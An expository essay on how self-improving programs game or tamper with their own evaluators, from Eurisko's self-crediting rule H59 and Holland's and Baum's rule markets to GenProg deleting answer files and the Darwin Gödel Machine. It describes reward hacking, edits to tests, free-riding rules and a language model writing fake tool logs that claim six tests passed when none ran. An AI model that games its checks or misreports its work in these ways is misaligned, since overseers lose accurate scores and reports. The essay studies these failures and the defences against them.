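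The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. A programmer who goes by White_Flame recounts the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found*. While chatting about how freely Lenat had once offered AM, White_Flame looked up the passage in the thesis and searched for the file names. The search led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's online archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, which held Lenat's own directories, including files for AM, Eurisko and Traveller. A password had protected them until Lenat died, so earlier searches had missed them.

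White_Flame had not yet tried to run anything and described the code as dense and often uncommented. According to a later update on the same page, another user, seveno4, got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern version of the Interlisp system Lenat wrote it for. In the instructions seveno4 published, a user installs Medley, compiles and loads a file called EUR, then starts the program with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints.

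So the program was real, and its credit system can be inspected. But H59 does not appear in the 20 March log, White_Flame's announcement or seveno4's instructions. A source file would normally contain the rules that Lenat typed in, whereas H59 arose during a run. It would have survived only if he saved the program's units afterwards and kept H59 among them, and he had good reason to delete it.

Running Eurisko today could still fill the main gap in Lenat's account. A researcher could trace how a name on a credit list changes a rule's Worth, or add a rule that puts its name only on conjectures with a high Worth and see how far its score rises. A rise to 999 would make Lenat's explanation much more secure, but a very small rise would be harder to interpret, because he kept changing the program and the version that runs today may not be the one that produced H59. Waiting for the rule to arise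 again would be a weaker test, since Eurisko made many of its changes at random.

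## Putting the evaluator out of the program's reach

Deleting H59 would have removed one bad rule, but the program could have produced another like it. Adding code to check whether a rule had done any work before giving it credit would not have solved the problem either. Lenat saw that the rules could change this safeguard, because they had full access to Eurisko's code. They could also have changed any further safeguard added to protect the first. He therefore set apart a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

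Eurisko did change its own code. It had units for 200 common Interlisp functions and for about half of its own functions. One of its conjectures was that EQ, which tests whether two things are the same object in memory, is a stricter form of EQUAL, which also accepts separate objects with the same contents. It could then replace EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few changes of this kind improved the program, but most introduced bugs. Such a change could also have broken a safeguard written in ordinary code, even if no rule was aimed at it. If the safeguard used EQUAL to compare two lists of names, a switch to EQ would make it treat two copies of the same list as different.

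The protected level did not fit well with the rest of Eurisko's design. Lenat had seen no need to separate rules about rules from other rules, because he thought a distinction was worth making only if it brought some advantage. Eurisko later made this distinction itself and kept it, because running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. But the distinction was only a category in Eurisko's data, and it did not prevent the program from changing anything. H59 gave Lenat a reason to add a separation that the program could not change.

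His paper does not describe the protected code in detail. That code may have contained the formula for Worth, the routine that wrote credit lists, the function that changed slots, or some mixture of these, and each choice would have given quite different protection.

### Locked code and false records

If the designer of the small program locks only its scoring code, each of the other four places needs its own repair.

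| Place | What a rule can still do | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the scoring code | Swap test cases that a conjecture fails for ones it passes | Store the test cases where rules cannot write |
| Stored scores | Change 90 to 900 | Let only the scoring code write scores |
| Credit record | Add its own name | Have protected code write the names from what it observes |
| Rule that pays out credit | Send all 90 points to the last name on the list | Lock this code too |

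Most of these repairs extend the lock to more of the program. The credit record is harder to protect because something has to supply the names to be credited, and in Eurisko the rules did. If Lenat had locked the function that stores the list but still let each rule supply the names, H59 could have added its own name, and the locked function would have stored the false entry.

The part of the program that runs the rules could instead keep the kind of log that would catch Rule D:

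1. Before a rule starts, protected code notes its name.
2. While the rule runs, every new unit and every change to a slot passes through protected code, which logs the change under that name.
3. When the rule stops, protected code fills in the credit list from the log. Rules can read the list but cannot write to it.

Eurisko already did part of this by recording the new units that each rule created. Under the full scheme, the log would have shown that H59 ran but created none of the conjectures it put its name on, so it would have received no credit for them.

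The log would also have to track chains of tasks, because when H1 proposes a task and H5 later carries it out, H1 should get some credit even though it isn't running when the new unit appears. Even an accurate record of which rules took part doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, a rule that only added a short English description to every good conjecture would have a genuine entry each time.

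To measure a rule's contribution, the program could repeat the work without that rule and compare the results. This is feasible for three rules and a quick test. In the Traveller runs, a single simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, and a heuristic's benefit might appear only many battles later. Testing every rule this way would have taken far more computing time than Lenat had.

Locked code is also only as safe as the code it calls. If the protected part of Eurisko relied on the function EQUAL, and a heuristic could redefine EQUAL, the heuristic could change what the protected part did without touching it. The lock therefore has to cover every function the protected code uses, including basic ones.

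The protection also has to cover every way of writing to memory. Lenat reports that Eurisko discovered it could use the function NCONC in place of APPEND. Both join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC alters the original, which makes it faster but riskier. A rule that fetched a stored credit list and used NCONC to attach its name could change the list without calling PUT, the normal function for changing a slot, so a check inside PUT would miss it. In a related case that did happen, Eurisko discovered atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp, and was then able to wreck its own environment by overwriting part of their data. Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program had the ability.

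### Samuel's fixed weight

Lenat locked code, but a designer can also let a program adjust most of its evaluator and keep a single number fixed. Arthur Samuel described such a program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), more than twenty years before H59.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the best move for itself at each turn and that its opponent would choose the worst for it. In the version that learned to adjust its scoring, the formula was a weighted sum:

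score = fixed weight × piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measured a feature of the position. The program could change the weights *w* and replace a weak feature with another from a list of 38. It could not change the weight on piece advantage, which compared the program's pieces with its opponent's, counting two kings as three ordinary pieces.

Samuel wanted to improve his program's scoring formula, but that formula was also his only measure of whether a score was right. His solution relied on looking ahead, which makes even a crude formula more accurate. The program saved its score for a position, played on, and compared the saved score with one based on looking ahead from the later position. If the early score was 10 and the later one 14, the program treated the early score as too low and gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favor. It repeated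 this after each move so that early scores would come to predict later ones.

But a formula can pass this test without measuring anything useful. In a footnote, Samuel gives the example of a formula that counts the squares on the board. The count never changes, so the early and late scores always agree and the program finds nothing to correct. Any other formula that gives every position the same score would also pass, although it would be useless for choosing a move.

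Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on piece advantage. When one side captures a piece, piece advantage changes, and the score changes with it unless something else compensates. The sign of the weight also determined whether the program tried to gain pieces or lose them. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only get better at losing its pieces, so he regarded the sign as part of the program's instructions, to be set by the experimenter.

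The protection was incomplete, because the adjustable weights could still cancel the fixed one. Suppose the fixed term adds 8 points for each extra piece, and a feature with an adjustable weight tends to rise by 1 with each extra piece. A weight of −8 on that feature would make the score nearly constant again. A large fixed weight makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The comparison of early and late scores also ignored who eventually won, so it could not show that the formula had lost its connection to winning.

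Samuel used a separate test to make winning count. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. A neutral part of the program then judged which had played better. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after a set number of black marks, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel meant this to free the program from formulas that no small change could improve. It could also have freed the program from a formula whose scores were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning.

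This second test was much harder to satisfy with an empty formula, because Alpha could not alter Beta or the rules of checkers during a game, but the test could still reward luck. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Samuel worried that one chance win could pass a bad formula to Beta, so he changed the program to require a majority of wins before Beta received Alpha's formula. He also found that the program credited positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the earlier positions that had prepared for them. After several such repairs, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Beta now changed its formula less often, partly because a programming error had disabled the transfer for some of the games.

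### Undoing changes that do not pay

Samuel's program could change its formula but not the procedure for changing it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2017) dates his work on systems that also improve their methods of improvement to his 1987 diploma thesis. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997), the learning procedure is part of the policy, the set of rules by which the system chooses its actions. The policy can therefore change how it changes itself. This is risky because a bad change to the learning procedure can spoil everything the system tries to learn afterwards.

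The remedy is a method for reversing such changes. Schmidhuber, in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, describes a learner that stays ready, throughout its life, to undo any earlier change if its reward per unit of time has not increased since then. The learner keeps a stack of its changes, with the newest on top and enough information to reverse each one. From time to time it runs a check. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and the surviving changes happened at times *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on up to *v*ₖ, the check requires that

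*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁)]/(*t* − *v*₁) < … < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*ₖ)]/(*t* − *v*ₖ)

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the oldest change must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life. If either condition fails, the learner undoes the newest change and checks again.

Suppose a learner earns 50 points in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It earns 60 points in the next 100 steps, makes change B, and earns 50 in the 100 steps after that. At step 300, its lifetime average is 160/300, or about 0.53 per step. The average since A is 110/200, or 0.55, and the average since B is 0.50. The learner undoes B because the average since B is lower than the average since A. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average. If the learner earns only 40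 points in the next 100 steps, the lifetime average and the average since A are both 0.50, so it undoes A as well. One lucky period therefore doesn't protect a change permanently.

This learner keeps no list of contributors to which a rule like H59 could add its name. It assigns credit by time, which it can measure without relying on any part of the policy to report its own contribution. Credit can still go to the wrong change. Suppose the learner had also made a useless change at step 90. At step 200, the lifetime average would be 0.55, the average since step 90 about 0.59 and the average since A 0.60. The useless change would pass because a good one happened to follow it. The method can't easily exclude this case, because it is also meant to credit changes that help only by preparing the way for later ones.

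The policy can change its behavior, its learning procedure and, in the 1997 version, when the checks happen. A policy that put off the next check would keep its bad changes longer, unless fixed code forced a check after a certain time.

The policy must not be able to alter the comparison, the clock, the stack or the count of rewards. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber's 1994 report on the approach, has the system maximize its total reward over its whole life. If the policy could write to that total, a change that added one point at every step would look like an excellent improvement, and the success-story algorithm would keep it. The extra points would also count towards every earlier change still on the stack, so useless changes would look better too. The check protects the learner from changes that lower the measured reward, but it can't detect tampering with the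 measurement.

### The Gödel machine

Finding out whether a change helps by trying it could be a serious mistake if the change does permanent damage. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a design that would require proof that a change helps before running it. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine begins with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, the formula for what it should maximize. The proof searcher tries to prove that a certain rewrite of the code, made now, would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search. When it succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite.

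The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher and its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile by its current utility function. Its initial axioms and proof rules serve the same purpose as Lenat's protected code, because they determine which first rewrite is allowed.

A valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite if an axiom is false. Suppose the axioms state that a certain block of memory never changes, but another process sometimes overwrites it. The machine could prove that a rewrite is safe and then fail when it runs the new code. Accurate axioms can also allow a bad rewrite. If the utility function adds up the numbers in a reward register, and the axioms correctly state that the machine can write to that register, the machine may be able to prove that writing large numbers there is an improvement.

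The demand for proof also rules out many useful changes. A programmer may have good reason to expect a new search method to work better without being able to prove it, but a Gödel machine could not adopt that method without a proof. This makes the Gödel machine more useful as a theoretical standard than as a practical way to build software. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on test results instead of proofs.

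### The price of a lock

A system can't improve the parts its designer has locked. If Samuel's ratio of three pieces to two kings was wrong, his program could never correct it, however many games it played. It could adjust the other weights to compensate, but those adjustments would work against the fixed term that kept its scores tied to the game. The program also couldn't add to Samuel's list of 38 features. He would have liked it to invent its own, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

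Locking some parts of Eurisko would have lost little. A lock on the control code, for example, would only have prevented the bugs that the program kept introducing there. The basic Lisp functions are a harder case, because protected code depends on them and Eurisko did find an improvement in one. Lenat describes how a heuristic suggested putting an EQ test at the front of EQUAL to make it faster. To his surprise, this worked, because a small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp for the machines he was using, made EQUAL much slower than EQ when its two arguments were the same object. The bug was fixed at once.

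Preventing a program from changing its code need not stop it from reading the code or experimenting on a copy. Eurisko could have found the faster EQUAL in a copy and left Lenat to decide whether to install it. A change to EQUAL is fairly easy to judge, since a person can check that the new version gives the same answers in less time. A change to the credit formula would have been much harder to judge, because the new formula would give different scores by design, and Lenat would have had to work out for himself which scores were better.

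## Rules that pay each other for credit

A rule in Eurisko could add its name to a credit list without giving anything up, so H59 could sign every good conjecture. In the classifier systems of John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, a rule pays for the chance to act and recovers the payment only if a later rule or the outside world pays for the result. Holland introduced these systems in 1976, the year Lenat conceived Eurisko, and presented the first working one with Judith Reitman in 1978.

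The money is only a number stored with each rule. When one rule pays another, the program subtracts points from the first rule's number and adds them to the second's.

### The bucket brigade

Holland's payment scheme is known as the bucket brigade because credit passes back from rule to rule, like buckets along a line of people. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe it roughly as follows:

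1. The system keeps a list of messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s. The environment posts some of them and rules post the others.
2. Each rule has a condition and a message of its own. The condition 1_0 matches both 100 and 110, because the blank accepts either digit.
3. Every rule that matches a message makes a bid based on its strength, which is its store of points.
4. The highest bidders post their own messages for the next cycle. Their bids go to the rules that supplied the messages they matched.
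5. Some messages cause an action, such as moving a robot one step. If the action was useful, an outside critic adds points to the rules active at that moment.
6. The system deletes bankrupt rules and replaces them with new ones, each with a starting sum.

The strength of a rule that acts therefore changes like this:

new strength = old strength − bid + payments received + reward

Suppose that rules A, B and C each start with a strength of 100 and bid 10 percent of it. A responds to a message from the environment, B responds to A, and C responds to B and earns an outside reward of 50. A pays 10 to the environment and gets 10 from B, so it still has 100. B pays 10 to A and gets 10 from C, so it also still has 100. C pays 10 to B and gets the reward of 50, so it ends with 140.

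On the second pass, C bids 14 and B's strength rises to 104. On the third, B bids 10.4 and A's strength rises to 100.4. The reward has reached the start of the chain without any central list of contributors. After many passes, all three strengths approach 500. At that strength, a 10 percent bid equals the reward of 50, so each rule pays out as much as it takes in.

### A rule that repeats a message

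Now add a rule P that only reposts B's message in a slightly different form, and suppose that C happens to match the copy instead of the original. C then pays P, and P pays B. If P also starts at 100, the strengths develop like this:

| Passes | Without P: A, B, C | With P: A, B, P, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 140 | 100, 100, 100, 140 |
| 10 | 128, 206, 361 | 105, 128, 206, 361 |
| 50 | 455, 486, 498 | 400, 455, 486, 498 |

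P gets exactly what B would have had without P, and B drops to what A would have had. After ten passes P has 206 points, while B, which did some of the work, has 128. In the long run all four rules approach 500, so P becomes as strong as the rules whose work it benefits from.

P creates no points and pays every bid in full, so checking that the accounts balance would not expose it. The same check would have exposed H59, which paid nothing for its entries and apparently received new credit created by the program instead of credit moved from other rules.

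### Short chains and shared rewards

Long chains were a problem even without free riders like P. In a chain of ten rules with the same 10 percent bids, the first rule would have only about 110 points after 50 passes. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, addressed the difficulty of assigning credit when many rules fire between one outside reward and the next. These systems use their assessment of existing rules to decide how to modify them, so they may discard a useful early rule before its credit arrives.

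Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg published a critical review of classifier systems in 1989. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, cite it for the finding that these systems rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules. They add that classifier systems never linked rules to solve interesting problems.

Baum and Durdanovic blame part of this on how the systems shared rewards. Many rules could be active at once, with no clear way to assign the outside reward to one of them, so the system usually divided it among them. A rule could then profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Suppose a useless rule matches the same message as C and also bids 10. If the two split the reward of 50, the useless rule gains 15 points and C's gain falls from 40 to 15.

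Another problem came from using bids to set priorities. A programmer might give a rule for a special case a higher bid so that it overrides a general rule. But if the special rule bids 20 and the next rule in the chain bids only 10, the special rule loses 10 points each time it acts and eventually runs out. Baum and Durdanovic point out that a chain is stable only if, on average, each rule is followed by one that bids more. Many programs that a person could write in Holland's rule language would therefore become unstable once the payments began.

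In 1995, Wilson responded to the disappointing results with a new kind of classifier system. It rated a rule by how accurately it predicted its payoff, rather than by the size of the payoff. This made a rule's rating depend less on its place in the chain, but a free-riding rule with a steady payoff could still predict that payoff accurately.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already changed the payments themselves in his 1987 thesis. According to Kwee and colleagues, Holland's economy could create money from nothing, and Schmidhuber's systems were the first to require that the total amount of money stay constant except for outside rewards and consumption. One of them still allowed agents to steal money from each other and use it for a while in ways that did not help the system. The rule could not prevent this because theft leaves the total unchanged.

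### A market for Eurisko's heuristics

In *Comparative Ecology*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler (1988) consider what a conserved currency could do for Eurisko. They treat the program as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for computing time, and look for its evolutionarily stable strategy, a behavior that no rival can displace once it is common. They identify that strategy as "self-rewarding".

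Their main example is H59, though they don't give its number and they say it claims credit for heuristics instead of conjectures. They also report, on Lenat's authority, that Eurisko consistently found ways to enter infinite loops when it ran for long periods. They regard both problems as the evolution of parasites, which use up resources and return nothing of value.

Miller and Drexler argue that Lenat's protected code could solve this only if it included everything that assigns scores, which would prevent the program from changing a large part of itself. They also doubt that a ban on self-reward would be enough. If one heuristic regularly gives another a high score, the second benefits when the first gains influence. A heuristic that passes some of its resources back to one that scores it highly, which they call a kickback, will therefore tend to spread.

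Suppose two useless heuristics each add 10 points to the other's score every round. Neither rewards itself, but after 20 rounds both have gained 200 points. If each heuristic instead has to transfer the 10 points from its own balance, the transfers cancel out. If each is also charged 1 point per round for computing time, two heuristics that start with 100 points each will have none left after 100 rounds. The same applies to a larger ring of heuristics, because the group can gain points only from outside.

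They sketch a version of Eurisko based on this principle. A heuristic would charge its users for the cost of running it, plus a royalty for the heuristics that created it. If it had several creators, they would split the royalty under an agreement made in advance. Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, extends the charges to storage and processor time, which owners would rent out. Outside funders would supply the money and pay only for final results. The program could then change the heuristics that judge intermediate work, which Lenat's lock might have frozen.

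It would be harder for a rule like H59 to profit in such a market. If it added its name to a royalty agreement, its share would have to come from the other creators, so heuristics that included it as a partner would earn less than those that did not. But this works only if H59 cannot edit the agreement after the others have made it.

The design therefore still needs a lock to keep programs from forging currency or seizing each other's property. Miller and Drexler rely on encapsulation, which prevents one program from reaching directly into another's data. This lock would cover less than a lock around every scoring heuristic, and it wouldn't need rules for judging which ideas are good. Miller and Drexler presented their conclusions as hypotheses to test, and their paper reports no trial of a market-based Eurisko.

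### Hayek's auctions

Eric Baum built a market of this general kind, a system called Hayek that he introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). Its prices estimate future reward and decide which program acts next. In a later paper, Baum and Durdanovic name Eurisko and Holland's classifier systems as examples of systems that do not enforce property rights. Their account of Eurisko relies on Lenat and on Miller and Drexler, so it adds no independent evidence about H59.

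Hayek consists of many small programs, called agents, each with a store of wealth. The whole world has a single owner at any moment, and the owner alone can act on it. Control changes hands by auction:

1. Each agent simulates running its program on the current world and estimates how valuable the result would be. It bids this estimate, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner.
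3. The winner performs its actions and collects any reward from the world.
4. Hayek holds another auction, and the winner of that one pays the current owner.

In Hayek, a rich agent creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives it some starting capital and takes a share of its profits, typically a tenth. Every agent pays a small tax on its computing time. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital.

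Baum and Durdanovic set three conditions: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and the payer loses exactly what the recipient gains. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs the owner nothing because it pays itself. If the agents also make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total the world pays the system. If one of the conditions fails, an agent may profit while the system as a whole does worse.

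The auction can remove a free rider like P. Suppose each action costs 1 point in tax and C can earn 50 from the world as B leaves it. C can then bid up to 49. P would resell the world to C unchanged for at most 49, so after its own tax it can bid at most 48. C outbids P and buys directly from B. But if C can act only after P has made some pointless change, P stays in business and B receives 48 instead of 49.

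### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The first stack is a model that the agents can't touch. They must rearrange the blocks in the other three until the second stack matches the first, and then declare that they have finished. The reward equals the height of the model and comes only at the end, so an agent that removes a wrong block early depends on later agents to pay for its work.

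In some runs the agents had a hand-written function, NumCorrect, that counted how many blocks from the bottom of the second stack were already right.

| Method | Goal stacks solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek with NumCorrect | 100 blocks almost always; 200 blocks almost 90 percent of the time in the best run |
| Hayek without NumCorrect | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek with winners chosen at random, weighted by bid | Never more than 6 blocks, even with NumCorrect |
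| Neural network with NumCorrect, on an easier version | 8 blocks |
| Neural network without NumCorrect, on an easier version | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | 70 percent of 3-block problems and 30 percent of 4-block problems |

The successful runs with NumCorrect produced populations of 1,000 or more agents that divided the work. A few removed wrong blocks from the second stack, most added blocks to it, and others declared the task finished. On the largest problems, hundreds of agents acted in turn before any reward arrived. These sequences are much longer than the chains of a few rules in classifier systems, and they are strong evidence that payments can pass credit back to much earlier actions.

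Baum and Durdanovic also tested breaking their own conditions. When they gave new agents money from outside the system, or a bug let agents create it, the agents quickly exploited the source and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed.

The paper treats the runs with randomly chosen winners as a test of property rights, because the highest bidder no longer reliably gets control of the world. Performance fell from 200 blocks to 6 in these runs, but choosing winners at random also often gives control to an agent with a poor plan. Some of the fall may have come from bad moves rather than poor credit assignment, and the experiment can't separate the two.

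Baum and Durdanovic reported that a later version, Hayek4, could learn to solve block problems of any size, but Kwee and colleagues had trouble getting similar results when they reimplemented it. When they installed the five rules of the published solution by hand, their system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. When it had to find the rules itself, it usually got stuck at about 5 blocks. They wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". Their results don't refute the original one, because they had changed several details, including the size of the reward and the number of rules per agent. But the results do suggest that sound property rules are not enough to make such an economy work.

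Their system also produced something very like P. In a small maze with one bit of memory, one learned route began with an agent that changed the bit from 0 to 1. The next agent moved north, and a third changed the bit back to 0. The first agent was useful only because the rule for moving north happened to require a 1. Every agent on the route bid 100, the full value of the reward, so the first agent earned back its bid even though its step was unnecessary, and no auction removed it.

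### Balanced accounts

Conservation prevents agents from creating credit from nothing. Two useless heuristics can't both gain by praising each other, and a rule like H59 can't gain points without taking them from another agent. But conservation doesn't ensure that points go to the agents that deserve them. P, a thief, and a rule that shares in a reward it did nothing to earn can all gain points while the total stays the same.

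Property rights stop theft, and an auction can remove some free riders if a better competitor exists. Miller and Drexler expected fraud to remain even in a well-protected market, because a program can sell worthless results under false pretenses. A central referee could prevent this only by understanding every promise one program could make to another. They hoped that buyers who checked what they received would drive out most dishonest sellers, but checking also takes computing time.

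Later work has examined when a payment matches a contribution. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a version of Hayek with Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. Researchers proved that this market produces the best overall behavior at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but a learning system may not reach that equilibrium. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an older proof for a related learning method ignored the competition between agents that makes these markets hard to analyze.

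*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies Hayek's auctions to agents that run on the same language model with different prompts. It shows that if the next winner's expected payment equals the discounted value of the work still to come, payments pass that value back to earlier agents. It also shows that, in certain workflows, a payment can match what an agent added at its point in the sequence, apart from a baseline set by the later steps. Both results need assumptions beyond the conservation of money, because payments can balance even when the prices are wrong.

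All these markets also depend on a reward that comes from outside. Hayek's agents could look at blocks, move them and declare the task finished, but they had no instruction for changing their wealth or the reward. An agent that could change the reward would have had an unlimited source of money, even if every later payment balanced. Money paid for a worthless conjecture would also pass back along the chain to every rule that helped produce it.

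## Programs bred or rewritten to pass a test they can edit

Unlike Hayek's agents, ordinary software can often change its own reward, because the test that scores it is also software and may sit on the same disk. Programs that improve by trial and error usually go through a loop like this:

1. Take a program from the current collection and make a changed copy, called a variant.
2. Run the variant on a test and record its score.
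3. Keep the variants that score well, and make the next ones from them.

Suppose a program passes 12 tests out of 20. One variant fixes a bug and passes 15. Another overwrites the file of expected answers with whatever the program prints, and passes all 20. Step 3 selects the second variant because it receives only the scores from step 2, and can't use them to distinguish an improvement to the program from a change to the test.

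### The deleted answer file

GenProg, a system from 2009, repairs bugs in other programs. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg makes random changes to the program, and the variants that pass more tests get more offspring. In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, its developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues value it mainly as proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

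A test's expected answers can be ordinary files. In a GenProg exercise from UMass, the faulty program is a simplified version of the code that disabled Zune music players on 31 December 2008. It passes 20 tests and fails 4, and the files of expected outputs are in the same folder as the program.

In one project, the test compared a variant's output file with a file of trusted output. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described the resulting "fix" on a slide in his keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) as deleting the trusted file and outputting nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that after several generations, many of the project's variants suddenly had perfect scores, but researchers found on inspection that they were still broken. One variant had deleted all the target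 files when it ran, and the test then gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers.

Unlike H59's false entries, which benefited H59, this deletion benefited every variant equally, so the loop could no longer separate good variants from bad ones. Giving each variant its own fresh copy of the files would make things worse if the comparison still used that copy, because only the variant that deleted its files would get a perfect score, and the loop would then favor its offspring. The comparison has to use a copy that no variant can access.

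Most of GenProg's other bad repairs left the test alone:

- A web server had a security bug in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. None of the five original tests checked that POST worked, so GenProg removed it. A sixth test led to a good repair.
- A test of a sorting program checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list.
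- A limit on processor time was meant to catch endless loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used almost none.
- Two pieces of test code disagreed about how to read a program's exit status, so a variant that always crashed registered as passing.

These are cases of specification gaming, and better tests or more careful test code can fix them. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. That question would not have exposed the weakness in the file comparison, because an empty program would presumably have failed while the trusted file was still there.

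GenProg's variants could also affect much more than the answer files. Some killed the process that had started them, and others used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg. One group of variants sent developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the researchers about spam. None of this would have raised a variant's score, so the loop would not have selected for it.

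### Flaws in simulators

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several of the best known involve a flaw in a simulator, but in none of these did a program change the simulator's code.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Correcting the arithmetic would have removed the false score, but locking the simulator's files would not. GenProg's test files did need locking, because the expected outputs were correct but a variant could delete them.

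Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots come closer to tampering. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground undetected between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells out again, which moved the robots along. The robots could not edit the simulator, but their body size determined how accurately it measured them. This still seems to be gaming rather than tampering, because the simulator was designed to set its time step by the number of cells. The researchers raised the minimum size and changed the calculation of the time step, among other repairs.

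Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test. Protecting the test's files would not have helped, since no organism had altered the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing organisms as soon as they would have outpaced their ancestors.

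### Agents that rewrite their own code

Random mutations rarely produce a working change to a test. A language model can read the surrounding code and write an edit of many lines that runs the first time, so it can change an editable test more easily, whether or not the edit is meant to do that.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that repeatedly edits its own code, using test results instead of the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that runs the model and gives it tools. The agent rewrites the harness but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

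The system keeps an archive of agents, and each new one is made as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

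*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a reanalysis of the system's logs, gives the rule for choosing parents. If *s* is an agent's score from 0 to 1 and *c* is its number of children, its chance of selection is proportional to

σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

For an agent with no children, this gives 0.047 at a score of 20 percent and 0.5 at 50 percent, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has four children, its figure falls to 0.1, and it is only about twice as likely to be picked as the weaker, childless agent. A false high score would therefore bring an agent more descendants, though each child would reduce its chance of being picked again.

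After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some of the gap between these two gains may be luck, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The hidden tests could also have influenced the edits, because the model that proposed improvements for Polyglot had access to their results in the logs.

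Most of the gain still looks real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered during the search. An agent that had only found a way to cheat on SWE-bench would be unlikely to do well there.

### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, counts such fake logs as reward hacking in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. But the benchmarks ran their own tests, so a fake log could mislead the agent without raising its score.

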